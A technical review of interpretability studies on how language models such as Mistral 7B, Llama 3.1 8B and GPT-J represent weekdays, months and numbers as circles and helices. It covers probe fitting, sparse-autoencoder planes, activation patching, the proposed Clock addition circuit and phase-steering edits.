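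The exact-shift rate and the logit difference could differ a lot here. Suppose the prompt is about five days from Tuesday, and the edit changes Tuesday to Monday. The predicted answer is Saturday. But Mistral outputs Friday when the prompt is actually about five days from Monday, so a perfect edit would also produce Friday, which the exact-shift rate counts as a failure. The logit difference only compares Saturday with the original answer, Sunday, so the same run could count as a success.

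The models' normal accuracy gives a rough idea of what to expect from a perfect edit. Each combination of new start and offset occurs equally often among the patches. If the edited model behaved exactly as it does on the real prompt, the exact-shift rate would be:

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 99% |

On weekdays, then, a rate of 60% could mean that the edit worked almost perfectly. Comparing each edited answer with the model's own answer to the real question, right or wrong, would be more informative. Llama on months would best test the plain exact-shift rate, because the edit would cause nearly every miss. The published evidence for the circle is weaker for months than for weekdays.

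For each of the four offsets, the grid in the maps includes a point at radius 1 within 2° of each day's ideal position. Counting the top answers at those 28 points would give an approximate exact-shift rate for layer 5, but the paper doesn't report a count.

### Editing a plane found without day labels

The circular probe is fitted to only seven labelled days, so it might find a circle even if the model doesn't store the days in one. Engels and colleagues also tried the edit in a plane they had found with a sparse autoencoder.

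A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. Training penalises it for using many directions at once, so it describes each activation with only a few. Researchers hope that these directions will correspond to meaningful features. Engels and colleagues trained their autoencoders for Mistral on more than a billion tokens of general text and instructions, with a dictionary of 65,536 directions for each layer.

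Such a dictionary could describe every point on a circle with two directions at right angles, but most points would require both. It is often more efficient to learn many directions spread around the circle and use the nearest one for each point. Neighbouring directions in this set are very similar, so a clustering method can find the set without information about what it represents.

For layer 8, Engels and colleagues linked each direction to the two most similar others, removed the weak links, and treated every connected group as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000 by eye. They found circles for weekdays and months, but no other features of this kind as clear. Words for the weekend also sat on the weekday circle, between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" sat on the month circle, between December and January.

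The researchers also tested whether the circles in GPT-2 were truly two-dimensional features. A cloud of points in a plane might instead be two independent features, as latitude and longitude might be, or a mixture of features that never occur together. They scored 1,000 clusters on how poorly these simpler descriptions fitted. The weekday circle ranked 9th, the circle for the years of the 20th century 15th and the month circle 28th. These high ranks are a reason to edit both coordinates of a weekday together instead of looking for a separate meaning in each.

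In Mistral, the second and third principal components of the weekday cluster define the plane. When Engels and colleagues projected activations from the weekday task into this plane, the days also formed a circle. They then fitted a circular probe within the plane and used it for the same kind of edit. They still used labels to determine where each day lay within the plane, but not to choose the directions in the dictionary.

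They compared it with the ordinary circular probe at layer 8, where they had fitted both, and then used the same two probes to edit neighbouring layers. The average logit differences, where lower is better, were:

| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Probe in the autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane was somewhat less effective, though its score of −2.01 still means the new answer was about seven times as probable as the original. At layer 6, the ordinary probe left the two answers almost equally probable, while the autoencoder's plane worked even better than at the layer it came from.

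Layer 6 contains a usable circle, since a probe fitted there worked slightly better than the autoencoder's plane. The failure must therefore come from using the ordinary probe from layer 8 at layer 6. A likely explanation is that the probe is trained to read the day, but the edit uses it in reverse to write one. Some of the probe's weights may serve only to cancel out other variation among the 49 prompts at layer 8. These weights help with reading but also tilt the plane in which the edit writes, and at layer 6 the tilted plane may no longer line up with the directions the model uses.

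The autoencoder was trained on activations from a huge range of text, so it was less likely to fit quirks of these prompts. Engels and colleagues suggest that it may find features that are more "true", or at least more robust. The comparison covers only one task and layers 6 to 10 of one model. The researchers chose the weekday cluster by eye because it looked like a circle, but they didn't choose it for its effect on the answers, so its success makes it much less likely that the original result was an accident of fitting a circle to seven labelled days.

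## Can a point on a fitted helix stand in for a number when a model adds?

Modeling numbers with a formula is a harder test than modeling weekdays with a circle, because the formula has to produce a usable activation for each of a hundred values instead of seven. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this test on GPT-J, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and their helix vectors had about 86% of the effect of real activations. They also proposed a circuit that turns the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, but their evidence for this circuit is much weaker than their evidence for the helix.

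GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums correctly when the prompt included the instruction "Output ONLY a number." Kantamneni and Tegmark got much worse results with bare sums such as "37+25=". On bare sums of numbers up to 100, *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports 55.9% accuracy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports 23% with numbers up to 300. The helix experiments therefore describe GPT-J on fairly easy sums with a helpful prompt. Llama 3.1 8B is far more accurate, but the simpler design of GPT-J's MLPs makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

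### Fitting the formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the activations after GPT-J's first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost linearly. Over a longer range it jumped at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. They found the periods with a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values into waves. The wave of period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, because the transform of an odd number of values has no wave with a period of exactly 2. They acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation and justify including the period with later causal tests.

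In the prompt, a comes before b, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones in GPT-J, so the activation on a's token is the same whatever b is. At each layer, the helix is therefore fitted to only 100 distinct activations, one for each value of a. Reducing them to 100 principal components loses nothing, since 100 points can vary in at most 99 directions. The regression fits the nine functions in B(a) to each component separately, and reversing the PCA turns the coefficients into the matrix C.

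The sine for T = 2 is always zero, which leaves eight of the nine functions. Five of the eight depend only on the last digit: one for T = 2 and two each for T = 5 and T = 10. Placing the ten digits in arbitrary positions would take nine such functions, so the formula restricts where the digits can go. It leaves out the waves with periods 2.5 and 3.33, which also repeat every ten numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a strong component of period 2.5 in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL. GPT-J's helix may be missing a similar component, although Kantamneni and Tegmark picked out only 2, 5 and 10 among GPT-J's short periods.

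### Replacing a number with its fitted vector

Suppose GPT-J is adding 37 + 25, and the edit should make it add 43 + 25. Kantamneni and Tegmark first run 37 + 25 normally and record the logit for 68, the answer to 43 + 25. They then run 37 + 25 again, replace the activation on 37 at one layer with C·B(43), and record the same logit. The score is the increase in that logit, averaged over 100 pairs of sums. They also tried the real activation for 43 and three other substitutes, and repeated the procedure at every layer and on five other tasks. The table gives each substitute's score at its best layer.

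| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

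The polynomial's low score on addition helps explain the helix's high one. A polynomial with terms up to a⁹ has at most eight turning points, but the last digit cycles ten times between 0 and 99, so the polynomial can represent a number's approximate size but not its last digit. Its score of 3.09 is roughly what size alone would give, and most of the helix's further 4.12 presumably comes from the shorter periods. Leaving out the straight line lowers the helix's score by only 0.38, probably because the T = 100 circle also indicates size. The published table has no error bars, so a difference that small may not be reliable.

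Principal components are a harder baseline for the helix to beat, because the first nine preserve more of the variation between the 100 activations than any other nine directions could. The helix preserves less of this variation but still scores higher, so its directions must better match what GPT-J uses when it adds.

On addition, the correct answer's score (logit) is still 1.13 lower with the helix than with the real activation. This gives the correct answer about a third of the weight it would otherwise have, before the weights are normalized into probabilities.

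The experiment tests whether the helix is sufficient, but it doesn't sweep through phase shifts. Each inserted vector fully encodes a whole number, so GPT-J could pass the test even if one of the circles had no effect on its output.

### Checks on the fit

To test for overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still beat the principal components. This is good evidence that the formula can produce numbers it wasn't fitted to. But if the fit leaves out 43, it probably still includes 13, 23 and 73, which have the same last digit. The split therefore tests whether the formula can combine a familiar last digit with a familiar size, but barely tests whether the digit 3 lies between 2 and 4 on its circle.

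In another check, the researchers removed every number ending in 3, fitted a helix with only the T = 100 circle to the rest, and projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. They conclude that the numbers lie on a continuous curve. The result supports this for the T = 100 circle, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. Repeating the check with T = 10 would be a stricter test, because the fit would have to predict the position of a final digit that was missing from its data.

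They ran a control with shuffled numbers and also showed that the method works on the second number in the sum, where the two prompts differ in b instead of a. To test whether the helix is necessary, they removed its directions from a's activation. This test would be more informative if they had also removed the top nine principal components for comparison. Those components carry more of the variation, so if removing them did less damage, the effect of removing the helix couldn't be explained by the amount of variation removed.

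### Where the helix does less well

The helix has 95% of the real activation's effect on subtraction, but it performs worse than the nine principal components on three other tasks.

The most surprising of these is "x − a = 0, find x". GPT-J only has to repeat a, yet the helix achieves just 68% of the full effect. The activation must contain something else that helps GPT-J output the number. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix achieves 66% of the full effect, barely more than the polynomial.

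The last digit affects division by 5 only through whether it is below 5, which may be why a polynomial that tracks only size can tie with the helix. But the principal components come close to the full effect, so the activation also contains information relevant to division that neither the polynomial nor the helix captures. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers probably have further structure that the helix misses, but remain confident that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

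The helix's better result on a mod 2 is weak evidence. The polynomial scores 0.88, close to the real activation's 0.98, even though it can't alternate between odd and even numbers. The polynomial may raise the logits of both 0 and 1, and measuring only the correct answer's logit can't distinguish this from a real change of parity.

### The proposed Clock circuit

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for ordinary addition, even though they also have a straight line, because the line isn't precise enough. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and tried adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J scored over 80%. A rough calculation explains the low score. Over the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per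 number. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, only about 18% of sums land within 0.5 of the right answer. On the T = 10 circle, consecutive numbers are 36° apart, so errors of a few degrees do little harm.

They therefore propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm. GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27, and the proposed circuit has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices on their own tokens.
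2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into logits for the answer.

The patching experiments support the first step. For the second, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched GPT-J's 448 attention heads on the last token. Just 20 of them restored 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. To work out what each head did, they compared its total effect (TE), which includes everything later layers do with its output, with its direct effect (DE) on the logits. They also replaced the head's output with fitted helices and measured how much of its effect survived. A head gets two scores:

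```
moves a and b:    (1 − DE/TE) × H(a, b) / H(a, b, a+b)
outputs a+b:      (DE/TE) × H(a+b) / H(a, b, a+b)
```

H is the effect that remains when the head's output consists only of the helices in brackets. A high first score means the head supplies the operands, a and b, to later layers, and a high second score means it writes the answer, a + b, into the logits. By this method, 11 of the 20 heads supply the operands, five write the answer, and the other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both.

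They then restricted the heads to these roles, so that a head classed as moving a and b could output only those helices. The restricted heads kept almost 80% of the effect of the same 20 heads without the restriction, or about two-thirds of the effect of all 448. The classification is a useful approximation, but it leaves a substantial part of the attention heads' contribution unexplained.

Mamidanna and colleagues found independent evidence for the copying step by blocking attention between tokens. Llama 3 8B still added three numbers almost as well when tokens received no information about one another before layer 15 and the last token could then attend to the others in only two layers. All remaining computation took place at the last token. GPT-J showed the same pattern when adding two numbers, though less strongly.

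The evidence for the next two steps comes from the MLPs on the last token. Patching 11 of them restores 95% of the effect of patching all 28. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix for a + b becomes a better substitute for the real output, and most of the MLPs' effect passes through later layers. From MLP 19 onwards, the substitute gets worse and the MLPs affect the logits more directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as a change from building the answer's helix to reading it. At some layers, the nine-function helix for a + b replaces the last token's activation better than 27 principal components do.

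They call this "compelling evidence" for the Clock algorithm, but it is mainly evidence about the form of the answer. A model that represents numbers as helices might well represent its answer as one too, however it computed it. For example, if the model looked up the last digit in one table and the tens digit in another, the last token could still hold the helix for a + b.

### What individual neurons read

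To study the computation more closely, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the inputs to single neurons. Each MLP in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons. A neuron computes a preactivation, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. It then passes this sum through a fixed nonlinear function and adds the result to the activation along the neuron's own direction.

They estimated every neuron's importance from gradients because patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would have taken too long. When they kept the top 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest, GPT-J still correctly completed 80% of the prompts. They measured accuracy because ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's average logit but lowered accuracy. Those ablations may have helped a few prompts a lot and done nothing for the others.

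The preactivations of the top neurons rose and fell periodically with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each neuron, they fitted the formula

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ·t + Σ_T c_Tt·cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T) ]

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for each of the four periods. The coefficients c set the strength of each term, and d shifts each wave. That makes 27 fitted values per neuron, which have to reproduce its preactivation on 10,000 sums.

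With all other neurons ablated, GPT-J performed about 75% as well with the fitted preactivations as with the real ones. It answered 80% of prompts correctly with the real ones, so it would answer about 60% correctly with the fitted ones if the ratio holds for the full set of neurons. This is a demanding test, because errors in thousands of neurons can accumulate. The fits also support the two stages, since the a and b terms dominate in MLPs 14 to 18 and the a + b terms dominate in later MLPs. Roughly 700 neurons are responsible for most of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of them are in layer 19 or later.

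Nikankin and colleagues interpret neurons of this kind differently, arguing that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron follows a simple rule and many small contributions favour the right answer. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and others respond when the result is in a certain range. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit or whether it is even.

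Some of these rules are hard to tell apart from waves. A neuron that responds to one remainder after division by 5 has a period of 5, so it would fit either account. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 fits the heuristic account better, because the line and a single wave of period 100 can't produce such a narrow band. Neurons like this could explain part of the performance that the fitted preactivations lose.

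Nikankin and colleagues also tested GPT-J. For each prompt, they removed neurons whose rules applied to it, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of other neurons. A Clock circuit would probably produce the same result. Neurons tuned to the phase of a particular sum would respond most strongly to that sum, and removing them would reduce accuracy most on prompts with that answer.

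### The missing multiplication

The Clock algorithm uses identities that multiply the sines and cosines for a by those for b. A neuron's preactivation is just a weighted sum of its inputs, so in an MLP like GPT-J's the multiplication has to come from the nonlinear function that follows.

Squaring is a simple example of how that could work. Write w for 2π/T, and suppose one neuron squares the sum of the cosines while another squares the sum of the sines. Subtracting the second result from the first gives

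(cos wa + cos wb)² − (sin wa + sin wb)² = cos 2wa + cos 2wb + 2·cos(w(a + b))

The Clock needs the last term. Each of the first two depends on only one of the numbers, and other neurons could cancel them. A large group of GPT-J's neurons could approximate the result of squaring, though individual neurons don't square their inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses such trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the computation. They show that a group of MLPs takes in the helices for a and b and outputs the helix for a + b. They also note that small networks have learned other ways to do this step. In some networks that use the Pizza algorithm, the MLPs get from half the angle of a + b to the full angle by a form of numerical integration.

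*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes stronger evidence for an addition circuit than periodic activity alone. The circuit should also form products of one factor from a and one from b. In image-generating models trained on modular addition, the study found the separate factors in the attention layers and their products in the MLP. An equivalent result for GPT-J would identify neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 whose outputs contain these products and show that removing the products damages the helix for a + b.

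In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one MLP that fall into groups by period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the phase of the sum. Llama's MLPs compute two weighted sums for each neuron and multiply them, which GPT-J's MLPs don't do. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the start through one weighted sum and the offset through the other, but on plain addition all 28 read both numbers through both weighted sums. The result makes a period-by-period calculation more plausible in general, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-J adds this way, because its neurons work differently.

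Feucht and colleagues also say that earlier work, including the GPT-J study, did not demonstrate how such geometry is "implemented or used in computation". This criticism is fair for the addition step but too strong for the patching experiments, in which replacing a number with its helix changed what GPT-J computed.

### GPT-J's wrong answers

If GPT-J reads its answers from a helix, the most likely wrong answers should be those closest to the right one on the four circles. An answer off by 10 has the same position as the right answer on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and is 36° away on the circle with period 100. In the toy calculation with equally weighted circles, the right answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer off by 1 scores 1.12.

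GPT-J's errors follow this pattern. It gets 19.5% of the sums wrong, and in more than half of those cases it answers with a number. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern using prompts with four worked examples and numbers up to 260, where 93% of GPT-J's errors were off by a multiple of 10.

The errors of 10 don't seem to come from forgetting to carry, which would make an answer 10 too low. If that were the cause, nearly all the answers that were 10 too low should come from sums that need a carry. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the last digits were not significantly more likely to add up to more than 10 in these cases than in the others. A forgotten carry also can't explain the answers that are 10 too high.

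A late neuron that responds to a + b with a certain period often raises and lowers the logits of possible answers with the same period. In GPT-J's final logits, the strongest period is most often 10, so the model also gives high scores to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. Straight lines fitted through these logits almost always slope downwards, so GPT-J slightly favours smaller answers. This would explain why its errors are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

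The details don't entirely match the simplest Clock, which scores candidate answers with plain cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons' effects on GPT-J's logits are periodic but too complex for simple trigonometric functions to describe well. Many of these effects have a period of 200. Sums can be as high as 198, and 38 and 138 are at the same point on each of the helix's four circles, so the neurons with this period may help to separate answers below 100 from those above.

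A test on another model connects the size of the errors to particular periods more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition until it got 99.7% of sums right, then filtered waves out of its layers' outputs. Without the long-period waves from the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short-period waves from the attention layers, it got the approximate size right and missed by less than 6. This suggests that when GPT-J misses by 10, its short-period circles are working but its information about size is too imprecise.

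The imprecision could arise when GPT-J computes the helix for a + b or when late MLPs turn that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the second stage, but ruling out forgotten carries doesn't rule out a helix that is already slightly wrong when it reaches those MLPs. Researchers could test this by taking sums that GPT-J gets wrong and patching in the ideal helix for a + b on the last token before layer 19. Errors of 10 would then persist only if the readout were faulty.

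## Does changing only the phases of a number change the answer as predicted?

Replacing the whole activation on a number's token with a helix vector in GPT-J didn't isolate the effect of the phases. A stricter test changes only the phases, which are the number's positions on the circles, and keeps the rest of the activation the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits produce exactly the predicted answer in about half to four-fifths of runs, and they work best when the circles are several times larger than normal. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google, they almost always fail.

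### Removing and keeping whole frequencies

An older and weaker test removes entire frequencies, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2024 with the GPT-2 XL they had trained on addition. They treat each layer's effect on the logits of the possible answers, 0 to 520, as a sum of waves, and their filter makes the smallest change to the layer's output that cancels the unwanted ones. Accuracy, which was 99.7% without a filter, became:

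| Outputs filtered | Periods above 10.4 removed | Periods up to 10.4 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the short-period waves from the attention layers alone lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs alone lowers it by less than two, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. Each part must compensate for much of the other's loss, so filtering one part at a time understates how much the model depends on these waves.

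Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied one-layer transformers that did arithmetic modulo 113 in two invented languages with no shared tokens. For each language and task, they recorded the MLP's activations on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and picked the five frequencies strongest in the patterns that vary with the answer. When they kept only these five frequencies and the average activation, mean accuracy was between 94.1% and 100%, depending on which operations the models had learned. When they removed the five and kept everything else, accuracy fell by about 99 percentage points, roughly to chance.

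Both studies show that the models depend on certain frequencies. They don't show that the phase encodes the number, because removing a circle moves every position on it to the same point. The only prediction is that the model will fail, and it would fail in the same way whichever number each position stood for.

For example, Riemenschneider and Frank's models trained only on addition represented answers in almost the same directions in both languages. Removing the directions found in one language reduced accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. Yet reading the model's final activation for a sum in one language with the other language's number tokens gave the right number only 1.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance. The models relied on the same directions in both languages but represented the same number at different positions within them.

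Modular addition allows this because

(a + δ) + (b + δ) = (a + b) + 2δ

If a language model shifts all its inputs δ places round the circle and all its answers 2δ places, every sum still comes out right. Removing the circle wouldn't reveal this shift, but writing in a particular phase would, because the model would then produce the wrong number.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares how different language models represent numbers. It finds periodic components in all of them, but a linear probe can separate the numbers only with certain choices of training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. A strong component of period 10 therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit from it.

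Zhou and colleagues explain that a phase edit, which changes the balance between cosine and sine, would slide a wave's peaks along the number line. For a wave with a period of 10, it could move the peaks from numbers ending in 8 to numbers ending in 9. Their experiments remove waves but don't shift their phases.

### Turning the circle for one digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fitted a separate circular probe to each decimal digit of a number. On held-out numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral splits numbers into single digits, so the activation on the last digit must also contain information about the earlier ones. A single circular probe for the whole value, with a period of 1,000 or 2,000, gave the right number no more than about 1% of the time.

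They then edited Llama 3 8B at layer 3 as it completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". They reversed the sign of both circle coordinates for one digit, which rotates the point by 180° and should add 5 to that digit without carrying. Doing this to the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. This is strictly a rotation, and the easiest one to get right, because reversing both signs works even if the circle is stretched into an ellipse.

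Levy and Geva did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999:

| Digit turned | Exactly the predicted number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

Edits along a straight line of number values hit their target less than 1% of the time, and swapping in a random number would hit it 0.1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but most edits don't produce the target number.

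The "close" column is harder to interpret. Levy and Geva define a close answer as one nearer to the target than an error of 1 in the edited digit. Read literally, this definition would count only exact answers as close when they edit the units digit, so it presumably includes errors of exactly 1. In that case, an answer can be up to 100 away from the target and still count as close when they edit the hundreds digit. A random number below 1,000 would count as close about 19% of the time for hundreds and 0.3% of the time for units. The result for units is therefore much stronger evidence than the similar figure for hundreds.

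The near misses may come from turning only the period-10 circle. Suppose the model also has circles with periods 2 and 5, as Llama 3.1 8B does, and the edit changes a units digit from 2 to 7. The digits 2 and 7 share a position on the period-5 circle, so it doesn't need to move, but the period-2 circle still marks the number as even. If the three circles count equally and each candidate's score is again the sum of the cosines of its phase gaps, 6 and 8 both score 2.12, while 7 scores only 1. The model would then miss by one because the edit left the parity unchanged. Levy and Geva suggest instead that the model may have other copies of the number, or may have passed some information on before layer 3.

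*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) extends the digit account from how models represent numbers to how they calculate with them. It identifies circuits that each work on one digit position in simple arithmetic, and uses targeted interventions to support that role.

*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026) describes an experiment on a much smaller network, a transformer with 4.8 million parameters trained on division modulo 97. Changing the phase of one frequency produced the intended answer only 1.7% of the time, while changing the phases of all seven frequencies that the network used produced it 95% to 100% of the time.

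### Steering sums in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues made this kind of edit in a full-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in May 2026. They changed the sum that the model computes, rather than the start or the offset that it adds together. They edited the output of layer 18 on the last token of the prompt, where their other experiments had found the sum and a small group of neurons that write its circles.

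The researchers first ran the model on additions such as "8 + 5 =" and recorded its activations at the last token. For each period T from 1 to 150, they trained one probe to predict the sine of the sum's phase and another to predict the cosine. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring values of T. From these longer periods they chose 50 and 100, partly because those fit a base-ten system.

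To steer a prompt towards a new sum n′, they take its activation h and do the following for each period:

1. Read the current position with the two probes: ŝ = w_sin·h + b_sin and ĉ = w_cos·h + b_cos. Here w is a probe's list of weights and b is a constant.
2. Measure the current radius, r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²).
3. Calculate the phase of the new sum, θ = 2πn′/T.
4. Set the target position to 10r·sin θ and 10r·cos θ.
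5. Move the activation along each probe's direction until the probe reads its target. For the sine, this means adding (10r·sin θ − ŝ)·w_sin/‖w_sin‖² to h.

The last step uses the formula in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text divides by the length of w once instead of twice, so it gives the right point only if that length is 1.

The number of periods depends on the task. For each task, Feucht and colleagues chose the periods whose probes overlapped with the subspaces they had trained to control its answers. One question in the hours task, which uses a 24-hour clock, is what time it will be four hours after 13:00.

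| Task | Target sums | Periods edited |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 to 23 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 |
| Months | 1 to 12 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| Weekdays | 0 to 6 | 2, 5, 10 |
| Hours | 0 to 23 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

The paper isn't entirely consistent about the months task. The caption of a plot of these overlaps says only periods up to 10 overlap significantly on that task, but the edit also uses periods of 20 and 50.

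Take the prompt "What is four months after March?" March is month 3, so the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Steering the sum to 6 should make the model answer June. Each circle has to move back by one step:

| Period T | Phase of 7 | Phase of 6 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | −72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | −36° |
| 20 | 126° | 108° | −18° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° | −7.2° |

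After these turns, all five circles are consistent with 6, which avoids the conflict caused by turning only one. The edit also enlarges every circle tenfold, so it is not a pure rotation.

None of the periods is 12, and Feucht and colleagues trained the probes only on sums, never on months. If the edit works, Llama 3.1 8B must represent the result of a calendar question in much the same way as the result of an addition. Such a success would also be hard to explain as a quirk of the probes' training data.

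### How often the steering works

In Feucht and colleagues' plots of average output probabilities, all four tasks show a strong diagonal, with the highest probability usually on the target. The averages for months cover 288 × 12 = 3,456 runs. Each month is the correct unedited answer to exactly a twelfth of the prompts, so the prompts alone can't have produced the diagonal. The weekday result depends on counting Saturday as 0, which the researchers chose because it gave the most consistent results.

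No month target is above 12, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model turns a steered sum of 14 into February. The additions use only numbers from 0 to 10, so they make little use of the circle with period 100.

Results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages. Feucht and colleagues plotted some of the month prompts separately and found that steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, while steering "three months after January" largely failed. The method may cause some of this unevenness because it multiplies each prompt's existing radius, so prompts with smaller circles are steered less strongly.

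The earlier work doesn't report how often the answer shifted by exactly the intended amount, but two later experiments on the same model do. Yudin, an independent researcher, trained similar probes on addition and repeated the steering. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with Fourier features made the intended value the top answer in 52% of runs.

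The next table gives Yudin's rates at two radii. The last column shows what Feucht and colleagues achieved at the same layer by swapping a trained subspace between two real runs.

| Task | Chance | Circles, 10 × radius | Circles, 5 × radius | Trained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4% | 60% | not given | 97% |
| Weekdays | 14% | 45% to 55% | 65% | 98% |
| Months | 8% | 65% | 79% | 85% |

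Yudin gives different weekday rates at the tenfold radius in different passages. The 55% comes from 68 prompts that the model already answered correctly.

All these rates are far above chance, so the phases carry the sum in a form that later layers can use. Intervening on the circles works almost as well as intervening on the trained subspace for months, but much less well for weekdays and addition. The comparison is only approximate. The prompts differ, and the trained subspace has an advantage because training selected it for its effect on the answer and the values put into it come from real activations. For weekdays, the uncertain numbering is another likely reason for the gap.

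### Why the circles had to be larger

If later layers read the sum only from these circles, and the probes found exactly the right directions, rotating the points at their normal radius should be enough to change the answer as predicted. The need to increase the radius as well suggests that at least one of these conditions is false.

One possible explanation, which Feucht and colleagues lean towards, is that other parts of the activation still favour the original answer. Suppose the rotated circles give June a lead of 1 over July, while everything else gives July a lead of 6. July then wins by 5. Multiplying the circles' radius by ten raises their contribution to 10, and June wins by 4.

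Yudin found evidence of such copies. Removing the 12 probe directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 69% to 67% on weekdays, from 66% to 62% on months and from 92% to 86% on addition. New probes trained on what was left found equally good circles for another two rounds. Editing only the first 12 directions would leave these other circles encoding the old sum.

But in another of Yudin's experiments, which used newly trained probes for each layer, removing 12 directions at layer 18 alone reduced weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%. Both experiments remove the same number of Fourier directions at the same layer, so the result must depend heavily on how the probes are trained or how the directions are removed. Until someone explains the difference, the small drops are weak evidence that the model can do without the first set of circles.

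The other possibility is that the edit pushes in slightly the wrong directions. Weights that are good for reading a position may be inefficient for changing it, as with the weekday probe that Engels and colleagues used outside its own layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Juan and colleagues compared the Fourier directions with a subspace they had trained to control the answer. On average, 13.1% of a Fourier direction's squared length, or about 36% of its length, lay inside that subspace. A push along the Fourier directions would have to be nearly three times as large to move the activation as far within the subspace as a push that lay entirely inside it. The tenfold radius therefore doesn't mean that the circles normally supply only a tenth of the signal.

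Enlarging the circles also shrinks everything else in the activation, because Llama rescales each activation before every attention layer and MLP. The edit therefore works partly by suppressing competing information, much as mean ablation does. Enlarging the circles too much damages the model. In Yudin's tests, a factor of 5 worked best on all three tasks, and at 20 the weekday and month rates were close to chance. Applying the tenfold edit at all five layers from 18 to 22 reduced the weekday rate from 44% to 6% and the month rate from 60% to zero, and the model stopped naming days and months.

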